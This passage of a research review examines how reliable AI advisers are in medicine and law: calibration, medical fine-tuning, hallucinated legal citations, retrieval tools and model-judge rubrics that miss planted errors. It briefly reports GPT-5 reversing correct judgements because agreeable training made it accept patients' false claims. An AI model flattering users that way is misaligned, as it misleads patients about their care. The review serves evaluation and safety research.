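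Developers can correct much of the average error in a model's stated confidence after training. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into the accuracy the model achieved on a set of labelled questions. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.243 to between 0.03 and 0.04 on medical image questions with fixed answers, and from 0.419 to about 0.04 on open questions. About 0.10 of error remained on a related measure that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin.

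A curve like this rescales confidence without changing the order of the answers, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one never drops below it. Rescaling makes confidence match accuracy on average, but it would not help much if the model's confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also requires correctly labelled questions from the field where people will use the adviser.

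Fine-tuning can improve calibration when the training pairs teach it directly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to report a confidence based on how consistently it answered the same question. On new questions from the same field, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while its accuracy stayed about the same. But a model that has learned a false rule will repeat it consistently, so this method would probably teach it to be confident in inherited errors.

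### General models against medical ones

A 2025 comparison tested 11 models on seven kinds of medical task and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, illogical or unsupported in a way that could alter a clinical decision. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four medical ones. The general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

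The comparison is good evidence about which of those models a clinic should have chosen, but poor evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the strongest commercial systems of its time. The medical group included MedGemma, a family of models with up to 27 billion parameters that Google built on its open Gemma 3 models. Medical models also tend to lag behind general ones because teams adapt them from general models that already exist. A small or old model would probably have done badly with or without medical training.

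Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. When researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step, its score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. If most errors are of this kind, adding question-answer pairs about medical facts would not fix them.

Other tests show the same pattern with smaller gaps. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that medically fine-tuned models did no better than general ones at supporting decisions on HIV care, except for MedGemma, which often came second. In *MedHallu* (2025), general models could beat medical ones at spotting hallucinated medical answers when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge.

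### The same model before and after medical training

A specialised model and the general model it came from differ only in the extra training, so comparing them controls for size and age. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made this comparison on questions about scientific articles, with the full article in the prompt. MedGemma and Gemma 3 did about equally well, and only one pair differed significantly.

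In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with and without medical fine-tuning. Clinicians wrote cases in a clean form and then in one closer to what a doctor hears from a patient. In one case, the patient denies drinking although blood tests clearly suggest liver damage from alcohol. The researchers counted how often a model changed its answer after judging the clean case correctly.

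| Result | Qwen3-8B | With medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements reversed when the patient contradicted the evidence | 27% | 50% |
| Correct judgements of urgency reversed when the patient used everyday language | 21% | 29% |
| Judgements that changed with the patient's sex, age or place of residence | 15% | 33% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the model medical wording but weakened the reasoning needed to notice a contradiction. That explanation would fit the imitation experiments, but they did not test it.

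The differences are less certain than they look in the table. Each row rests on at most 40 cases, all written by clinicians at one institution, and a model judge graded the answers. The reported significance tests compare each version's results on clean and altered cases, or the fine-tuned version with the best models, but never the two versions of Qwen with each other. A simple test on the counts in the first and last rows, treating the cases as separate samples, suggests that gaps this large would appear about one time in ten if fine-tuning had no effect. The fine-tuned version was also slightly better at extracting facts from emotional accounts, though both versions were very poor at it.

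In the paper's contradiction test, the fine-tuned model judged 28 of the 40 clean cases correctly, against 33 for the original model. This drop suggests that scores on clean cases gave some warning of the damage, although the paper states that they gave none.

Not every general model did well either. GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements when patients contradicted the evidence, the same share as the untuned Qwen3-8B, while the open model DeepSeek reversed only 6%. The researchers suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it too likely to accept patients' claims.

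Fine-tuning can also help a model. In the work on German statutes, one generated set made Llama less accurate and another made it more accurate. The matched pairs therefore do not support a rule that specialised training makes a model worse, but they do show that a developer has to test the fine-tuned model against the original. This is easy because the developer already has the original model.

### Where specialised systems do better

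MedGemma is the strongest case for specialisation among the open models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma was the smallest, yet it beat three of the five smaller models from other companies. The 27-billion-parameter version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. For a clinic that has to run a model on its own computers, this matters more than the lead of a commercial system it cannot use. But the models compared come from different companies as well as having different training, and MedGemma may have done well because Gemma 3, the model it was built on, was already good.

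Commercial tools for doctors have produced a sharper dispute. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items. The team had moved to newer general models by the time *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026. Darwin Research describes three stages: 500 exam questions, 500 items that measure agreement with expert clinicians, and 100 real queries that doctors had typed into a hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real queries without knowing which system wrote them. The general models outperformed the clinical tools in all three stages.

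The result did not surprise Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT. She told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that general models often outperform smaller specialised ones once they are large enough to take in data from the specialist field.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the reverse. Practising American physicians compared answers in their own specialties, again without knowing which tool had written them. They rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

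In one study, the general models won on real questions that doctors had put to a general model. In the other, OpenEvidence won on real questions from its own users. Doctors probably learn what each tool is good at and choose accordingly, so each set of questions may favour the tool it came from. A hospital would learn more from a blind test on its own doctors' questions than from either study.

Neither result provides much evidence about fine-tuning. According to heise online's *Medicine*, a news report on the *Nature Medicine* study, providers say they have optimised such tools with specialist training data or retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval alone could well explain the advantage in sources and ease of checking.

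### Refusing harmful requests

Some studies cited as evidence on the safety of medical models measure only whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil. A model that refuses to help someone obtain a controlled drug can still give a patient the wrong dose of a legal one.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese on requests that violate the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two language models scored the answers from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 9 throughout, while several medical models fell below 4 by the end of a conversation. The study includes two matched pairs of Qwen3 and II-Medical, a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned for medicine.

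| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The loss was larger in the bigger model, so small size does not explain it. The medical models' weakness also appeared in English. These pairs are fairly good evidence that this fine-tuning weakened refusals, but the scores don't measure whether II-Medical's ordinary advice is right. The researchers tested that separately with 287 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam, and the medical models as a group tended to score low there too.

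The likely reason is that medical question-answer pairs seldom include refusals, so the model doesn't learn to decline. The imitation experiments support this explanation. As Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA on more of ChatGPT's conversations, it produced less offensive text, because the conversations included ChatGPT's refusals and the model learned to imitate them. A developer who filters refusals out of a generated set because they look like failed answers may be removing the only examples that teach the model when to decline.

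## Advice that cannot be checked

Advice is verifiable when a reader can trace its claims to a named, current and applicable source that supports them. Verifiability is different from truth. If a model tells a driver the correct deadline for reporting a crash but names no statute, the driver has to research the question independently to confirm the answer. A false answer can also cite a real statute.

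*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, compares three answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. All three correctly answer yes. The first cites Obergefell v. Hodges, the Supreme Court decision that recognised the right. The second cites nothing, and the third cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. A reader can verify only the first answer from its citation. The study classes the second as incomplete. It classes the third as a hallucination because that answer falsely presents Miranda as support.

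Verifiable advice can still be false if its source is wrong, but the reader can see where the error came from, and the developer knows which document to replace.

### Four faults

An answer may include a claim without citing a source. Magesh and colleagues asked Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, about a doctrine that lets certain courts settle related legal issues. The tool gave the rule with a citation, then added an exception without one, drawn from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the tool leaves out citations to overruled cases but keeps their content. If so, readers have no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

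Advice may cite a source that does not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six invented decisions, among them Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

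A cited source may be real but not support the claim. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in Second Life, an online game. The cited decision does contain words to that effect, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Someone who skimmed the linked page could easily think the citation was right.

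The source may also be real but apply to another place or date. Lexis+ AI, a tool from the publisher LexisNexis, answered that if a driver fails to produce identification, police may search parts of the car where the driver could have hidden a wallet. It relied on a Californian case, Arturo D., and cited as support a later decision, People v. Lopez, which had in fact overturned Arturo D. The advice in TrafficSafetyGPT's training data to call the Gardai applies only in Ireland.

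Each fault in a legal citation needs a different check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that catches invented cases by comparing citations with more than 18 million in a database and flagging those it can't find. To catch overturned cases, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a decision. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the claim.

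### How question-answer pairs lose their source

When a teacher model writes training pairs from a statute in its prompt, each answer depends on both the question and the statute. The developer usually saves only the question and the answer, so the new model learns to produce the teacher's answer without the statute in its prompt.

After training, the content of that answer is spread across the model's weights, along with everything from pre-training, and nothing links a statement to a particular passage. A developer who has recorded the source of every pair can still correct the training set, but this doesn't help someone reading the model's advice.

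A developer can keep the citation in the answer, as the German statute pairs did with section 857. The model then learns to predict the citation like any other text. As with an expert's tone, it probably learns the usual form well before the right section numbers.

Restoring the sources takes a lot of work, and the result can still be limited, as a Chinese project shows. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that the answers in a public set of legal questions cited no relevant statutes. They had GPT-4-turbo write better answers, but it sometimes made up statutes. To correct this, a program extracted each cited statute, looked up the closest match in a database of real ones, and had GPT-4-turbo revise the answer to fit. This produced 12,149 question-answer pairs. The team generated another 3,883 from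 the text of legal provisions.

To test the trained model, Hu and colleagues defined the Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate, or NHSR:

NHSR = (1/N) × Σᵢ (nameᵢ × numberᵢ × contentᵢ)

N is the number of statutes the model cites. Each statute has three terms, one each for the name of the law, the number of the provision and the description of its content. A term equals 1 if that item is correct and 0 if it is not, so one mistake makes the whole product zero.

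Suppose a cyclist asks who must pay after a collision, and the answer cites five provisions. Two are fully correct. One has the right law but the wrong article number, one has the right name and number but misstates the rule, and one does not exist. The NHSR is 2/5, or 40%. Because the measure ignores missing citations, the model would have scored 100% if it had left out the three faulty ones, even if the answer still included the claims they were meant to support. A provision can also be real but irrelevant, such as a road-safety rule in an inheritance dispute, and the team scores relevance separately.

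The fine-tuned model reached a non-hallucinated statute rate (NHSR) of 38.4% on a benchmark of 1,988 questions, which includes road traffic law, so more than 60% of the statutes it cited had something wrong with them. It still scored well above GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which shows that training on corrected citations helped. The models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

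### Invented law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements in *Large Legal Fictions*, asking four models direct questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases, often accepted false premises in a question, and were poor at judging their own certainty. These rates are out of date, but one would expect a model that has to answer from memory to be weak on obscure cases.

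In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) studied essays, where the model decides what to cite. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered 21 questions from the exam's writing test under three conditions, producing 189 essays. A law graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. A name or number given alone had to match a real law or decision, and quoted text had to agree with the original.

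Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). The rate for laws is probably lower because commentaries, judgments and textbooks often repeat the articles of a code, while many precedents appear in only a few places.

In the first condition, the models received only the question. In the second, they also saw sample answers to other questions. In the third, the prompt added the text of relevant statutes, which a legally trained researcher selected. The table gives the share of all mentions of laws and precedents that were hallucinations.

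| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Across the three models, adding the statutes to the sample answers cut the rate of false mentions from 24% to 15%. Most of the drop came from o3 and Claude. GPT-4o made 17 false mentions with the statutes and 16 without them, and its rate fell only because it cited more. The prompts did not include precedents, which the models got wrong most often.

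The table also shows why a low rate can mislead. GPT-4o looks far more reliable than o3, but it made only about six mentions per essay, compared with o3's 29, and legal experts gave its essays much lower marks. A model that cites little has few chances to cite wrongly, but it also gives readers little to check. The 66.9% figure also needs caution, because o3 produced about four-fifths of all the hallucinations. One person did all the checking, and none of the models is recent.

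Courts have been catching invented material in filings. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. According to Hicks, most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

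Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The count omits filings that nobody challenged, so it can't serve as an error rate for any model.

The number of cases is now falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. At that pace the last quarter would total about 200, although late discoveries will probably raise the figure. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. That view is reasonable for invented cases, which a lookup can expose, but courts are less likely to notice when someone misdescribes a real case.

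### Real sources that do not support the claim

This fault can survive a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, in which the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The other side's lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

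*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a benchmark that measures how well language models can find such errors. American lawyers often follow a citation with a short description in brackets of what the case decided. The researchers had a language model write 849 accurate descriptions of this kind for 85 decisions of New York's highest court. They then generated false versions, for a total of 3,396 claims. About half of all the claims contradict the decision, for example by reversing its outcome, and another quarter add something that the decision does not mention.

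Seven models received the full text of a decision with one claim and had to label it as supported, refuted or not found. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it had also helped to build the test. On average, the models wrongly labelled 4.3% of the refuted claims and 15.4% of the not-found claims as supported. Llama 3.3 70B made this mistake with almost half of the not-found claims. The models did worst on claims that named a relevant precedent the decision never cites, labelling only 72% of them correctly.

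These checkers miss additions more than any other kind of error. This is a problem for generated advice because, in the medical audits of training pairs, teacher models fairly often added to their source but seldom contradicted it.

Demir and Canbaz also looked at the claims that at least six of the seven models misjudged. In one, a court had upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim described the case as an appeal about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that offense, but the decision doesn't include the description, so the benchmark labels the claim as not found. The label is strict, since a reader could confirm the description by looking up the section, but the models seem to have relied on what they already knew about the law instead of the text they were given. If the legislature had since changed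 the section, they would accept an outdated description in the same way.

### Medical citations

SourceCheckup, described by Wu, Wu and colleagues in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), is the main audit of whether sources support the medical answers that cite them. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covers five leading models, 1,200 generated questions and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4 checked the pairs, and its judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

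These figures are for whole responses, and a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each response contained seven statements and each statement had a 90% chance of being supported, only 48% of responses would pass (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Half of responses can therefore fail even when individual statements are fairly well supported, but a patient may act on any one of those statements.

Newer audits mostly check whether the cited source exists. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT all 70 questions with web search available. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in every detail. Only 8% of responses had a fully correct reference list.

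The test was strict in some ways. A small slip in a title made a reference incorrect, and a study missing from PubMed, a large medical index, counted as fabricated even if it existed elsewhere. But Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether a study supported the advice. They treat 49% as an upper limit on reliable citations. The errors look like those of a model reconstructing references from memory, since some titles blended two similar studies and some index numbers were wrong by one digit.

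Results differ widely between tools. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* concerns surgery for a birth defect in boys. Its reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, the commercial tool for doctors, but DeepSeek had fabricated 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references mentioned guidelines in too little detail to identify the document. An answer with such references sounds well sourced but is little better for the reader than one with no source. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covers intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions, found that 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok were fabricated.

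*When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that a reader needs to know whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A list of references often shows only that the sources exist. Yet in interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors said that checking a model's references reassured them about its answers. One liked a tool because it showed which sources it had used. Judging a source by its reputation is sensible, but it would not reveal that a model had cited a good journal for something the journal never published.

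### Retrieval and its limits

The main response to these problems is retrieval. A search program compares the question with a collection of texts, by keywords or vector similarity, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The prompt then includes the documents that fine-tuning on question-answer pairs alone leaves out, and the tool can show them to the reader.

Retrieval also makes updates easier. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* keeps clinical guidelines separate from the model so that a new version can take effect at once. If the guidelines were trained into the model, a developer would have to retrain it to update them.

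In 2024 some legal publishers advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested that kind of claim with 202 questions they had publicly registered in advance, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was both correct and properly sourced, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without a source.

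| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, kept its rate down largely by not giving complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, its hallucination rate was 46%, about the same as Westlaw's (44%) and far higher than Lexis+ AI's (21%). Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average, which left more room for error and more to check.

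The promise about linked citations was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Retrieval from a database of real cases makes citations of invented cases much less likely, but it does less to prevent the other faults. The researchers traced the remaining hallucinations to several causes.

Lexis+ AI sometimes retrieved the wrong text. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term with similar wording. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the tool's hallucinations.

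Sometimes the text was about the right subject but had no authority over the question, because it came from another jurisdiction or a court had overruled it. This contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. Similar wording is a poor guide to authority, since an overturned rule and its replacement often use nearly the same words. Practical Law's tool presented an abandoned test for abortion laws as current while citing three articles about its reversal, one of which mentioned the overturning of Roe v. Wade in its title.

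In other answers, the model had suitable text but misread it, as it did with the announcement by Second Life's owner. Such reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. Westlaw's tool also claimed that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

The rates are out of date, because the team ran its tests between March and May 2024 and noted that LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The team also chose difficult questions on purpose. The causes of the errors will last longer, because a stronger model can reason better about a passage but still depends on the search to find it. In the Japanese study, a person picked the statutes, which came close to ideal retrieval, and o3 still got 23% of its mentions wrong.

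Users may also not know whether a tool retrieves anything. In the ChatGPT audit, the researchers could not tell which answers had involved a web search. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that an AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings.

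A tool can make an answer easier to check by attaching a source to each statement instead of listing sources for the whole answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* combines retrieval with a program that splits a medical answer into single facts and links each one to a supporting document. The paper cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this form considerably more than ones with conventional explanations. Greater trust is useful only if the linked passages support the facts, and PARCEL suggests that models are weakest at detecting when they don't.

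## What automatic checks catch and miss

A developer can run automatic checks on generated pairs before training, on the fine-tuned model's answers during testing, and on each answer before a user reads it. The checks are cheap enough to run on every item, while no team of experts could review them all. They are good at removing malformed text and catch many contradictions of a known source, but they often miss a wrong number in an otherwise sound answer.

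### Filters on generated pairs

In *PharmAI*, Anantharajan, Loganathan and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for pharmacy students. They took 600 passages from textbooks on pharmacology, pathology, biochemistry and physiology, and had a Google model write up to four question-answer pairs about each. A program kept a pair only if it passed five filters:

- The answer has at least 25 words.
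- The question ends with a question mark or begins with an imperative, such as "Explain".
- The answer contains no refusal, such as "I cannot".
- At least 30% of the answer's content words (words other than "the", "of" and the like) also occur in the source passage.
- The output is valid JSON, a format that lets a program separate the question from the answer.

The team says that the filters rejected about a fifth of the pairs, mostly for too little overlap, and that 2,144 remained. These numbers are inconsistent, because 600 passages with at most four pairs each give at most 2,400 pairs, and rejecting a fifth of those would leave 1,920.

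Only the overlap rule has much to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose a passage reads: "Paracetamol is the preferred painkiller for adults taking warfarin. Ibuprofen and aspirin raise the risk of serious bleeding, and patients on warfarin should avoid them." The teacher model swaps two of the drugs and writes: "Ibuprofen is the preferred painkiller for adults taking warfarin. Paracetamol and aspirin raise the risk of serious bleeding, and patients on warfarin should avoid them." Warfarin prevents blood clots, so following this advice could cause a dangerous bleed. The answer has 25 words, and all its content words occur in the passage. A stricter overlap threshold would still accept it, but would reject more correct answers that paraphrase the passage.

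The rule is better at catching answers that take nothing from the source. Even so, an answer with 20 content words passes if only six of them appear in the passage, and the other 14 can come from anywhere.

The refusal filter leaves no refusals in the training data, so Anantharajan and colleagues added some by pairing questions with the wrong passage in 5% of the examples and making a refusal the correct answer.

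In a manual check of 50 accepted pairs, 88% of the answers were rated correct, 9% partly correct and 3% incorrect, although neither 9% nor 3% of 50 is a whole number. The team planned to test what the filters contributed but postponed this because generating the data again would have cost too much, so the error rate without the filters is unknown.

A language model can take account of meaning, so some developers use one as a filter. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade all 100,000 pairs in HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of patients' questions and doctors' replies from a consultation website. On a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, only 27.68% of the pairs got a 1 or a 2.

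The criteria cover overconfident diagnosis and misinformation as well as openly harmful advice, so a poor grade does not always mean an answer is false. Such a high rejection rate could mean the data are bad, the judge is too strict, or both. A developer would need clinicians' grades on a sample to find out. Instead of discarding all the rejected pairs, the team had the model rewrite 45,000 answers, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the new versions.

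### Rubrics written by physicians

Word-overlap scores are a poor measure of how good advice is, so many recent tests use a model as the judge. A judge that only gives each answer a mark has to rely on its own medical knowledge and may favour long answers. A rubric narrows the task by listing points that a good answer must contain or avoid.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent example, HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics by 262 physicians who have worked in 60 countries. About 86% of the criteria each apply to only one conversation. The rest come from a list of 34 general criteria, which apply wherever enough physicians agreed that they were relevant.

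Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judge, normally GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a man asks about crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for suggesting that he chew an aspirin, and subtracts 8 for reassuring him that the pain is harmless. An answer that recommends an ambulance and 300 mg of aspirin scores 15/15. The same answer with 3,000 mg also scores 15/15, because no criterion covers the dose.

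OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 as the grader because it performed best in the company's own tests. Shi and colleagues used a model judge to label answers on another medical benchmark as safe or unsafe, and on a sample its labels matched clinicians' labels 88.8% of the time. Judges also agree with each other more often on specific criteria than on general ones. When Farrow and colleagues compared three graders on HealthBench, any two agreed on 88% to 91% of the criteria written for a single conversation and 71% to 82% of the general ones.

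### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues tested how often rubrics miss a serious error by planting errors in otherwise unchanged answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions, and two other models decided which of 13 kinds of clinical error would fit each answer. Where both agreed on a kind, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote the answer to include one error of that kind, without seeing the rubric. A program checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect a patient's care.

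In one altered answer about a child's ear infection, aspirin replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen as the example of a painkiller. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, which is rare but dangerous. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

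The team then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric and grader. It repeated the experiment on LiveMedBench, which uses cases from online consultations, and on HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
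| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On HealthBench, the planted error lowered the score less than a third of the time. HealthBench Professional did worst, and it has only about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has more than 11. Some of the score changes are noise. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs.

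The next table breaks down the HealthBench results by type of error. It leaves out failure to ask for information, which applied to only six answers.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Score fell | Rubric had no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 100% | 73% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 47% |
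| Urgent care advised without need | 72% | 47% | 47% |
| Important step left out | 94% | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 41% |
| Finding applied too broadly | 67% | 20% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 95% |
| Unjustified certainty | 67% | 18% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 88% |

Each percentage in the first column of figures rests on only 18 reviews, but every reviewer judged that the wrong doses and thresholds could change care, and these were among the errors that affected the score least. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention urgent care, but can't foresee every number a model might include. Even a relevant criterion did not always lower the score, since the rubrics had one for 65% of the omissions but the score fell for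 only 34%.

Longer rubrics didn't solve the problem. They produced fewer ties, but the extra differences favoured the altered answer almost as often as the original.

An experiment with MedHallu, a set of correct and false medical answers, supports the explanation that criteria have to name the fact at issue. A program with access to the research summaries behind the correct answers wrote very detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the chance that the correct answer outscored the false one, counting ties as half, was 0.79. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, that chance fell to 0.66 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

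The team also tried adding a criterion for each kind of error, such as citing fictional evidence. GPT-4.1 then detected 91% of the invented studies, but only 31% of the wrong doses and 17% of the wrong thresholds. Even the result for invented studies is doubtful. When the researchers replaced 30 invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 flagged 29 of them as fabricated, often because of the date. It also flagged eight of ten older real studies as fabricated. A judge trained before a speed limit changed might mark the new limit as an error, and a teacher model trained at the same time might supply the old one.

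Searching for evidence worked better. In 380 pairs with equal rubric scores, GPT-4.1 broke each answer into claims and looked them up on the web. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and judged that claim unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged the original text in 55.3% of the pairs. Nobody had established whether those passages were wrong, so some flags may be justified.

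Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than the ones a model makes by itself, and all the main results use answers from o3, an older model. A benchmark like HealthBench is still useful for comparing the general quality of models, but its average score is weak evidence that the doses in an adviser's answers are right.

### A model judge and the official examiners

In law, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) compared a model judge directly with official examiners in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. They had three models take the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Like human candidates, the models had two hours to write a judgment on a test case. To pass, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 and must make no cardinal errors.

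The official committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o then marked them too, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

| Model taking the exam | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
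| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee gave all three failing marks, but GPT-4o gave them all high marks. GPT-4o's totals put Claude first and were only five points apart from best to worst, compared with 29 points for the committee's.

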